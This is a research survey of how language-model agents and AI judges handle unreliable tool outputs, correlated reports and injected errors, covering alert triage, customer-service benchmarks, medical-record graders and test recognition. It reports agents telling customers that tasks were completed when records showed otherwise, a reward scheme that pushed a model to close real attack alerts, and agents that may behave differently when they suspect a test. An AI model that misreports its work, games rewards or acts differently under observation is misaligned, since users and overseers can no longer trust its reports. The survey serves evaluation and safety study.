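This improvement came more from attacks having several alerts than from the model's judgment. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but in the first three periods every affected attack had at least one other alert left. The pipeline would look dangerous if a tester counted only closed alerts, but counting only lost attacks would miss how much it depends on those extra alerts.

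*AlertGuardian* (2026) also runs other software before the language model. Graph-based models filter out noisy alerts about faults in cloud services, and the language model analyses the rest.

Training can make a model too ready to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model with rewards of +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing a real attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 40%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the run. Canale thinks the reward is a plausible cause but did not prove it, and a harsher penalty for closing attacks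 gave mixed results.

Other models make the opposite mistake. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-4o-mini treated 16 of 30 harmless alerts as real attacks on the smaller test set. GPT-5 recognised all 30 as harmless but missed one of the five attacks. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, the best design escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, while one self-reviewing design escalated 65. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the first gave the model a recording of the relevant network traffic and the second made it search for evidence.

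### Adjusting to a partner's track record

The models in Liu and Gao's study had no record of the analyser's past mistakes. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models such a record in 324 simulated collaborations, each with three decisions. The rules specified all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs and can delegate each to a partner or pay for a backup that always works. The partner is either good at a type of job, with a 90% success rate, or weak, with a 30% success rate, and starts with a 70% chance of being good. If the partner succeeds at the first job, that chance rises to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability, which would make it equally likely to be good or weak. This possibility lowers the chance that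 the partner is good to 72.5%. The last job is the same type as the first, so the partner would succeed at it with probability 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275, or 73.5%.

Since failure at the last job costs 12, delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the backup's 3.50. If the partner had failed at the first job, delegating would have an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup would be the better choice. The second job is of a different type, so its result should not affect the decision.

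GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 57 to 82%. Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both choices were optimal in only 31. For example, it paid for more protection than it needed after a partner succeeded, and bought an even more expensive contract after a partner failed.

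Most of the models also tested too often. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner wasn't worth the fee, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests had no expected benefit for later decisions, even ignoring the fee.

This seems to conflict with Liu and Gao's finding that models accept assurances without checking them. The studies used different models, but they also offered the check differently, which may matter too. Chu and Huang listed testing as an option, while an auditor reading a note has to think of checking it. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a useful audit whenever it was listed, but never chose the division of work that would have revealed the same kind of information. The same difference may explain why a separate verification call works better than an instruction within the audit.

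Telling a model how reliable its partner is does not consistently improve its decisions. When Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities, 18 of 396 decisions changed from wrong to right and 10 changed from right to wrong. The researchers ran each scenario only once, so some of these changes may be random variation.

Small models can even follow a source when told that it is no better than chance. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source of stated accuracy r. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). At 25% accuracy this factor is 1, so the hint should have no effect, and below 25% it should make the answer less likely. Yet two models with roughly 2 billion parameters moved towards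 the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Larger models may handle this better.

An agent can also estimate reliability from experience. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), two language models kept running estimates of six advisers' reliability. The estimates fell as the advice got worse but stayed around 20% when almost all of it was wrong.

Such a record for a code analyser would need to count alarms and assurances separately. At Tencent, 24% of the analyser's alarms were right, but that figure doesn't measure how often the analyser is right when it reports that code is safe.

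## Experiments with repeated and correlated reports

An agent often receives the same report from several AI classifiers. The more often those classifiers make the same mistakes, the less their agreement should count. Researchers have measured how often language models that act as judges make the same mistakes. They have also tested whether a language model that reads several reports takes into account that the reports may come from the same source.

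### Shared errors among AI judges

Developers sometimes ask several language models to judge the same item and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026) measured the value of such a vote in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three of the four datasets come from ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of these datasets, with equal numbers of low, moderate and high disagreement items, and treated the majority label as correct. In the fourth dataset, 1,000 items from RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers and is scored against a fixed answer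 key.

Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors across the items, then put the average correlation into the effective-number formula. On MNLI the average was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
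| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Each judge got roughly a third of the MNLI items wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000, but this happened on 51. Even when all nine chose the same label, which they did on 319 items, that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%.

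One possible explanation for the correlation is that some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided people to a similar extent. The average correlation fell to 0.06, and at that level nine judges would be worth about six independent ones. Difficulty that divides people therefore explains only a small part of the correlation. The test doesn't rule out items that are easy for people but hard for every model, and an agent needs to account for that kind of shared weakness.

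The answer key is also questionable, because when people disagree about an item, the majority label may only be the more popular reading, and nine judges who reject it aren't clearly wrong. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, and RewardBench, which has a fixed key, gave the lowest figure of all.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the human panels were simulated by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so their members could not share a habit that affected only some people. A panel of real annotators who had trained together might be worth fewer independent judges.

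Using judges from different developers helped little, since two models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Adding more judges also helped little, because five already provided only as much information as 1.96 independent judges on average. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

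These are mostly models from 2024 and 2025. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe loss for ten open-weight judges, models whose parameters anyone can download. Their average correlation was 0.206, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The loss was still large enough to change the conclusion of one comparison, in which the ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. The result was statistically significant if every vote counted as independent, but not if each pair counted as one observation.

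The correlation evidently depends on the judges and the task, so a tester has to measure it by running all the detectors on the same cases. To inject realistic errors, the tester can then pick a recorded case and copy all the detectors' answers from it. Drawing each detector's errors separately would preserve the individual error rates but remove nearly all the cases in which every detector is wrong.

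### Six reports from two sources

Even if the correlation is known, an agent may not use it. Shao and colleagues tested this with the puzzle they used to calculate exact values for agreeing reports, in which three reports relay a source's view of a hidden yes-or-no fact. In this test, there are two such sources, and a language model must estimate the probability that the fact is true. The prompt gives the initial probability, all the error rates, and the source of every report.

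Each report is again right 65% of the time. The experiment varies whether the errors arise in the source's view, which all three reports share, or in the relaying, which can go wrong separately for each report. The dependence is the correlation between the errors of two reports from the same source.

| Dependence | Source's view is right | A report reverses the view | Second agreeing report adds | Third adds | Three are worth |
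|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last three columns use one independent report as the unit. Such a report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, so three independent reports that agree multiply them by 1.86³, or 6.4.

At a dependence of 0.3, three reports can all be "yes" either because the source's answer is "yes" and all three relay it correctly, or because its answer is "no" and all three reverse it. If the fact is true, the probability of three "yes" reports is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or 0.387. If it is false, the probability is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³, or 0.135. The three reports therefore multiply the odds that the fact is true by 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, as much as 1.70 independent reports would.

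At 0.6, extra reports add very little information. Even an unlimited number could only reveal the source's underlying judgment, which is right 69% of the time. Knowing that judgment is as informative as 1.28 independent reports, and three reports already provide the equivalent of 1.27.

The researchers gave four models 2,976 of these cases, 744 at each level. Claude Opus 5.5's answers were within 0.1 percentage points of the right probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were in all but one.

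Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreement. As dependence between the reports rose, it treated three agreeing reports as worth about 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and then 2.9 independent ones. At full dependence, three reports amount to one piece of evidence, so it counted that evidence almost three times. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the initial probability in more than half of its answers.

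The near-perfect results relied on the numbers in the prompt. In a follow-up with 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the dependence between the reports in words and withheld the related error rates. Opus then matched the full-information answer in only 319 cases, and Sol in 435. The models no longer had the information needed to calculate that answer, so these counts aren't a fair measure of error. Opus still gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 at the 0.3 level, not far from the correct 1.70.

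### When counting each source once backfires

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this by telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source.

Their exact values imply that this rule wastes evidence unless the later reports are copies. If the initial probability is 50%, all six reports are "yes", and their errors are independent, the correct probability is 97.6%. Using one report from each source gives 77.5%.

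The instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate because they followed it in every case, replacing a correct method of weighing the reports with a cruder one. When the reports were independent, their typical error rose from almost nothing to 21 percentage points.

For Haiku, the effect depended on whether its overcounting was worse than the rule's waste of evidence. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors.

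| Dependence | Haiku without the instruction | Haiku with it | The rule followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| 0.3 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 0 |

As dependence rose, Haiku's own answers got worse while the rule's got better. The instruction therefore made results worse at dependence levels of 0 and 0.3 and improved them at 0.6 and 1.

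Some of the harm comes from counting each source only by its first report. If a source's first report is "no" and its next two are "yes", the rule still counts the source as a "no". Shao and colleagues calculated that a majority vote within each source would have less than half the rule's expected squared error at zero dependence, but they did not test this on a model.

Luna's results show why compliance is a poor test of such an instruction. At zero dependence, Luna matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer equaled the initial probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. Yet its typical error fell slightly, from 28.1 to 25.5 points. The instruction seems to have made Luna take somewhat more account of the reports.

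The researchers also tried a note saying that copies add nothing, while different reports from one source may add something. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models at any level of dependence. But at full dependence, it reduced Haiku's squared error by less than a tenth as much as the instruction did. A developer who doesn't know how dependent the reports are might reasonably prefer the note, while one whose agent mostly receives copies would do better with the instruction.

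### Verbatim copies and stated origin

Copies are the extreme case of dependence between reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet within the sample. Many of these articles came from news agencies or from papers with the same owner.

They then showed four models reports from invented news outlets and asked the models whether claims about invented people were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

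| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table of origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
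| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models had no information showing that these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at a similar rate. A high figure in the table therefore means only that the model readily accepts reports. The differences between rows matter more, because three identical texts are hardly stronger evidence than one.

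The two small models failed in different ways. Repeating a claim from a single outlet made phi4 more likely to accept it, and spreading the copies over three outlets increased the effect. Repetition from one outlet did not affect Llama, but it accepted most claims when the same text appeared under three outlets' names. The note about the shared source made no significant difference to either model.

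Llama and phi4 both accepted the repeated report less often with ten copies than with three. Prompt length may explain this for Llama, which also had a low acceptance rate (40%) when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. It doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% in the same test. Some of phi4's answers to longer prompts ran past the length limit, and the researchers counted these as not accepted.

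Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Three reports that are really one should be as convincing as one report, but Pro accepted claims 64% of the time with one report and never with the note. The forced choice between true and false probably explains part of this. When Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims with one report and all of the claims with the note, a much smaller change.

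Telling a model where evidence came from can also make it discount evidence that isn't repeated. Shao and colleagues report that in *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026), statements about the source could weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. This is a small effect, lowering the odds by about 4 to 11%.

Another remedy is to remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and gave phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Its acceptance rate for copied false claims fell to 9%, from 57–67%, while its acceptance rate for true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

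This works only as well as the copy detector. The detector based on text similarity found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second detector checks for names of people, places and organisations that are missing from the earlier report. It recognised most of the reworded articles but only 17% of the naturally occurring reports that drew on a common source.

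### Recognising a cue without using it

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how models weigh medical publications when several come from the same clinical trial. Each publication may contain something new, but the findings they share come from the same patients. Models that recognised this connection could still give the publications too much weight as separate evidence.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether 13 models recognize differences in the quality of evidence and whether they use them. In the scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, such as an item's location, and messengers relay their observations. The researchers asked each model in one conversation which observer had the better track record, and in another which claim it supported. They then swapped the track records, or changed whether the reports rested on independent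 evidence, and measured how far the model's choices shifted.

| Model | Recognises the better record | Shift when records swap | Shift when independence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
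| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify who had the better record, but two hardly used that information in their choices. These choices have no correct answer, so a larger shift isn't necessarily better. GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 doesn't show that it can't take independence into account, because it followed the better record so consistently that little else could affect its choice. The closely related GPT-6.1 Sol weighed dependent reports almost perfectly when Shao and colleagues gave it the numbers.

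In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found an even wider gap between how models check an answer and how they use it. When wrong answers to logic problems were presented as outside evidence, models adopted 93 to 100% of the ones they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

They also report that the combined effect of successive pieces of evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This isn't enough to show that a model allows for repetition. A second copy of a report should have no effect, so a model that gives it half the weight of the first is still double counting.

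### Errors that match the model's own

The correlation between AI judges also matters when one model reports to another. If an agent and its detector often make the same mistakes, the agent will often find the detector's wrong answers plausible. Kawada and Kellis tested this with 12 models in eight subject areas. They measured how likely each model was to give various answers unaided, then presented one of those answers to it as outside evidence. Answers that a model already favoured were more persuasive, even when they were wrong.

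In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. A quick check of the last digit would miss this error but catch 138, which is about as far off. If the model was already inclined to answer 137, the calculator's result would seem to confirm its mistake.

A careful agent would be much more suspicious of a report that matches an error the detector often makes, even if the report looks plausible. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, and half of its errors on this kind of problem consist of reporting 137 when the answer is 127. A report of 137 should then multiply the agent's odds of 137 against 127 by 0.9/(0.1 × 0.5), or 18. If the detector spread its errors evenly over 100 wrong answers, the same report should multiply those odds by 900.

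Kawada and Kellis found that errors typical of the receiving model reduced its performance more steeply than random errors at the same rate, so random wrong values may make an injection test too easy. A tester can collect typical errors by running the agent's model on the same questions without the tool and recording its most frequent wrong answers. These errors are more realistic if the real detector is another language model, but they are the worst case if it is a thermometer or a database, which is unlikely to share the model's typical errors.

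### Varying reports and origins separately

If a tester adds reports and origins at the same time, a rise in the agent's confidence could come from either. The number of reports and the number of origins therefore have to change separately. For an agent that handles security alerts, the test could use these four versions of one case:

| Alerts shown | Separate log events behind them | Right level of confidence |
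|---|---|---|
| One | One | Baseline |
| Three copies | One | Same as the baseline |
| Three | Three | Higher, by an amount that depends on how correlated the errors are |
| One that summarises three events | Three | Same as three alerts about the same three events |

The difference between the first two rows measures double counting. The difference between the second and third shows whether the agent counts new evidence. An agent that ignored every alert after the first would pass the first comparison but fail the second. A model given a strict count-once instruction might do this.

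The tester should keep everything else the same. Metales and colleagues found that outlet names, wording and prompt length can each change a model's answer, so the tester should use the same number of detector names in the second and third versions, add unrelated alerts to equalise the length, and randomise the order of the alerts. The tester can also run each version with the origin stated, with the origin available in the logs, and without any information about it. In a separate conversation, the tester can then ask the agent which alerts share an event, to distinguish an agent that didn't notice the connection from one that noticed and ignored it.

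In all of these experiments, the models answered questions and took no action. An agent with access to the logs could look up the origin of an alert, which these models could not do. Overconfidence changes what an agent does only if it moves the agent's estimate past the probability at which it would act. Suppose two sources each send three fully dependent reports of an intrusion that was initially 50% likely. The correct probability is 78%, but Haiku's average weights would give about 97%. An agent that disconnects a machine at 90% would wrongly disconnect it, while one that alerts an analyst at 50% would send the alert at either estimate.

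## What an injection test can show about a language-model agent

An agent that can search records can often check a report before acting on it. If it acts on an injected error anyway, the tester needs to know whether the agent had seen anything that contradicted the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, taken from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

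### When the counterevidence arrives

In one airline task, a customer asks the agent to change a flight. The agent calls the tool that updates reservations, which reports success even though the injector has blocked the update. The agent could discover the error by rereading the reservation. In one run, it tells the customer that it has changed the flight and reads the unchanged reservation only afterwards. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and then makes the same claim. The adoption rate counts both runs equally, although only the agent in the second run had evidence against the claim when it made the claim.

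He and colleagues included a case only after finding a sequence of ordinary tool calls that would reveal the error before the agent had to use the affected fact. Whether the agent saw this counterevidence in time, late or not at all therefore depended on what it looked up.

A record counts as counterevidence only if it concerns the right item at the right time, comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false record's source, and doesn't contain the injected error. Whether it refutes the error can depend on what the agent already knows. For example, a catalogue entry can't refute a wrong option in a customer's order until the agent knows which catalogue item the customer ordered.

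The study covers 120 cases, five models and 1,191 runs with an injected error. A model received a case only if it had first solved the same task without the error. The main results use one run per model and case, 536 in all. The table leaves out runs without a clear result and cases used only as controls.

| Injected error | Where the counterevidence is | Runs that adopted the error | Adopted when counterevidence came first |
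|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | In the same message | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong type of payment | In the same message | 89 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | In the product record | 47 of 58 | 15 of 25 |
| Update blocked but reported as successful | In the reservation | 101 of 141 | 17 of 57 |

In the 101 runs where agents adopted the blocked-update error, they had seen the counterevidence before adopting it in 17, saw it later in 27 and never saw it in 57. The adoption rate of 72% is a fair measure of how often agents accepted the false report. But they adopted the error in only 30% of the runs where they had seen the unchanged reservation in time, and in every run where they had not, so the main weakness was a failure to check.

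The models needed different remedies. GPT-5.6 Luna read the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error once. The model deepseek-flash read it in time in 25 of 30 runs but still adopted the error in about half of those 25 runs. In all 30 of its runs, deepseek-v4-pro adopted the error without ever reading the unchanged reservation. An instruction to read the reservation back might help deepseek-v4-pro, but it would do little for deepseek-flash, which usually read it already.

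In the altered-date cases, the same message gave the outbound flight and a return date before it, so the agents could have detected the error without looking anything up. All five models still used the wrong date every time. This is the study's clearest evidence that agents fail to act on visible contradictions, although it doesn't show whether the agents noticed the contradiction. The outbound date didn't reveal the correct return date, so a careful agent would have had to ask or look further.

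### Paired runs

As with driving software, a tester needs to compare runs of the same task with and without the injected error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that does this with a developer's own agent. The program records every tool answer in a clean run, then reruns the agent with one of the stored answers changed. A third run can repeat the same error with a possible fix in place.

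In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India. The tool's original answer is a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion, which the program replaces with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented the old figure as current, even though the altered answer included the year. The other two gave the newer figure.

Each agent passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. The agents did worst when the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error message. Even the best agent passed only 29 of 40 such scenarios.

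Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the average effect of an error by comparing pairs of runs. The injector changed one detail in the agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester. The tool then gave a correct answer to the wrong question, and the agent could notice the error only from that answer. Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the error raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%.

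Paired runs can also show why an agent resists an error. He et al. reran 56 blocked-update cases after altering the reservation record to agree with the false report. The agents adopted the false report in all 56 cases, up from 47, so those that had resisted it were relying on the record rather than on general suspicion of the tool.

In another set of 115 pairs, the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back. The number of runs in which the agent read it back fell from 61 to 18, and the number in which it adopted the error rose from 76 to 115. The error and the models stayed the same, so this change to the interface was enough to make every run fail.

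### Chance differences between runs

Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice under identical conditions at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. About 15% of the verdicts differed between the runs.

The paired results show signs of the same variation. In 286 pairs, the agent was wrong only with the injected error, and in 47 it was wrong only without it. A wrong city or date is unlikely to help the agent, so most of those 47 differences were probably due to chance. Chance should produce about as many differences in the other direction, so about 47 of the 286 failures, or one in six, were probably not caused by the injected error.

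Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios and got the same pass or fail result every time. The true rate at which results change between runs could still be as high as about 10%, and their other results suggest that outcomes do vary. The same Llama agent, with no remedy applied, passed 77 scenarios in one experiment and 72 in another. In the second experiment, a filter against hidden instructions appeared to raise the agent's score on server errors from 5 to 10 out of 10, although such a filter has no obvious way to help with a server error.

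The number of runs needed depends on whether the tester wants to measure an error's effect in one scenario or its average effect over many. If an agent fails a particular scenario 10% of the time without the error and 30% with it, a tester would need about 60 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer who wants to know whether a remedy fixed one specific failure needs that many runs. To estimate the average effect over many scenarios, one or a few pairs of runs per scenario can be enough, as in Gurram's experiment.

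Tests of remedies also need a control in which the agent tries again without the remedy. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, took 55 runs with wrong results, returned each to an earlier step and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded 16% of the time without any help and 45% of the time when Dubey also told it which automatic check its answer had failed. The message therefore accounts for about 29 percentage points of the 45% success rate.

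### Errors in text have no natural size

Engineers measure driving errors in metres and degrees, but text has no comparable scale. Error models for driving rely heavily on these units. Piazzoni and colleagues used them to fill empty zones with values from neighbouring ones, and Hanselmann and colleagues used them to limit how far a search could move from a typical error.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) gives examples from simulated hospital records. Changing a dose's unit from "mEq" (milliequivalents) to "mg" alters only a few letters but can make the dose dangerously wrong. Adding a trailing zero after the decimal point or reordering the fields of a request alters at least as much text without changing the meaning. The number of changed characters is therefore a useless measure of an error's size.

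Ghafouri instead used fixed rules to give each error one of four levels of potential harm. A dose ten times too high gets the highest level, and a dose ten times too low gets the second-highest. The level can also depend on the patient. For example, failing to replace magnesium gets the highest level if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL. Clinicians did not review these levels. The levels rank only potential harm, not how likely an error is or how easily an agent could notice it.

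Kawada and Kellis measured how likely a model was to give a wrong answer unaided, which is one possible scale for plausibility. But this scale differs for every model, so an error that is plausible to one agent may be obviously wrong to another.

An average over different kinds of error means little without a common scale. In the four groups that He and colleagues tested, agents adopted 386 of 498 errors, or 78%. The same agents would have had a higher rate if the test had included more altered dates and fewer wrong payment types, so testers should report the rate for each kind of error separately.

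### The agent chooses which errors it meets

A language-model agent receives a tool's error only if it calls the tool, whereas a car's cameras and lidar keep sending data regardless of what the driving software does. An agent that makes few calls can therefore look robust. In Gurram's experiment, injection raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate only from 94.9% to 95.4%. In 165 of the model's 175 runs with the injector on, the program executed no tool calls, so the injector had nothing to corrupt. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly reported that the model rejected 95% of injected errors.

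An agent with a lower adoption rate can still end up with more errors if it calls its tools more often. Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer to 2% of calls. One agent makes ten calls per task and adopts 20% of the wrong answers it receives. Another makes two calls per task and adopts 60%. The first agent adopts at least one error in about 4% of its tasks, and the second in about 2.4%. The first may still be the better agent, because its extra calls may prevent other mistakes. Comparing the two therefore requires the number of calls and the overall failure rate as well as the adoption rate.

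This freedom also makes it harder to build an error model from recordings. The recordings contain answers to earlier agents' calls, but a new agent may make different ones. AgentCheck replays stored answers as long as the agent makes the same calls, then sends any new calls to the real tools. This keeps the run going, but the real tools may contradict the injected error more readily than a faulty database would. For example, a database that is a week out of date will return old data for related searches too.

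AgentCheck also changes only one answer per run, so repeating the call returns the correct result. That probably explains why automatic retries raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. For a realistic test, the tester has to decide how an error affects every later call, including calls that were never recorded.

### Injected and natural failures

Errors that a tester invents may differ from those that agents meet or make in normal use. Dubey built monitors that raise an alarm when an agent's behaviour departs from the pattern of successful runs. They use signs such as the wording of each step, the tools called and the time taken. Depending on the set of runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, in which an agent keeps repeating itself.

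Dubey then ran agents 30 times without injecting anything, and 11 of the runs failed. In seven, the agent stopped without answering. In three others it made up a count, and in one it used unsupported search results. The monitors caught only one of the three made-up counts and did not rate failed runs as more suspicious than successful ones.

This suggests that success on injected failures may not carry over to failures that were not injected, but the evidence is weak. There were only eleven such failures, and most were of a kind that had not been injected. Dubey also ran these agents at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. Even monitors adjusted for that setting raised false alarms in 36% of successful runs, so the setting may explain much of the poor performance.

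Dubey's arithmetic checker, which recalculates the total in an agent's answer from the data the agent received, provides a more direct comparison. It caught all 26 made-up answers that Dubey had deliberately provoked, but only four of eight in later runs used as a fresh test. The numbers are again small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

Natural failures are often too rare to replace injected ones. Dubey's planned study of made-up figures needed at least ten cases, but 55 runs produced only two. A total of 175 runs produced nine, and at that rate a tester would need about 2,000 runs to collect 100.

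Some natural failures look like injected ones but have a different cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent told the customer that it had completed a task when the records showed otherwise. The blocked-update test leaves the customer in the same position, but there the agent is repeating a false report from its tool. In the 616 runs, the agents made claims that their tools' records did not support, so making an agent more suspicious of its tools might not prevent such failures.

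As in the alert-monitor example, a company can check its invented tool errors by comparing how the agent handles them with how it handles real errors from the logs. Mazumder and Lia wrote their data-quality errors by hand and say their findings should be read as a hypothesis.

### Recognition of the test

An agent that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in normal use. It might check its tools more carefully, which would make the adoption rate too low, or it might treat the false data as part of the exercise and use them, which would make the rate too high. He and colleagues, Gurram, and Mazumder and Lia did not measure how often their agents suspected a test, so the effect on their results is unknown.

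A simulated environment can contain clues that the agent is being tested. The hospital-record server in Ghafouri's study confirms every order but never saves it, so an agent that looked for its order would not find it. Implausible errors, such as the invented names in the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, can also reveal the test. AgentCheck probably leaves fewer clues when it runs with a developer's own tools, because it changes only one of the tools' real answers.

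Paired runs solve only part of this problem. An agent that recognizes the test from its surroundings is suspicious in both runs, so the difference between them shows how a suspicious agent reacts to the error. If the injected error reveals the test, the agent becomes suspicious only in the faulted run, and the measured effect includes the effect of that suspicion.

A tester could check for both problems by showing the model records of clean test runs, faulted test runs and ordinary work, and asking which ones came from a test. If the model can tell clean test runs from ordinary work, something in the test environment reveals the test. If it picks out only the faulted runs, the error reveals it. The tester could also compare adoption rates between runs where the agent's reasoning mentions a test and runs where it doesn't, although an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

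### Errors made by graders

A test also depends on the program or person that decides whether the agent failed. Ghafouri tested such graders by editing recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents search patient records and order tests or drugs. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one error. Six language models then judged the runs, alongside the benchmark's own grader and a program that checked each step against fixed rules.

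| Error in the run | Caught by the benchmark's grader | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of the six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check (38 runs) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral (60 runs) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value (60 runs) | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds of error (416 runs) | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because it examines only the final order, which was still correct. An overall detection rate of 91% does not show this gap. The rule-based checker and the judges missed different errors, so at least one of them caught the error in 97% of cases.

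The same gap appears in ordinary runs, though much less often. Of the 587 unedited runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, the rule-based checker flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify this decision.

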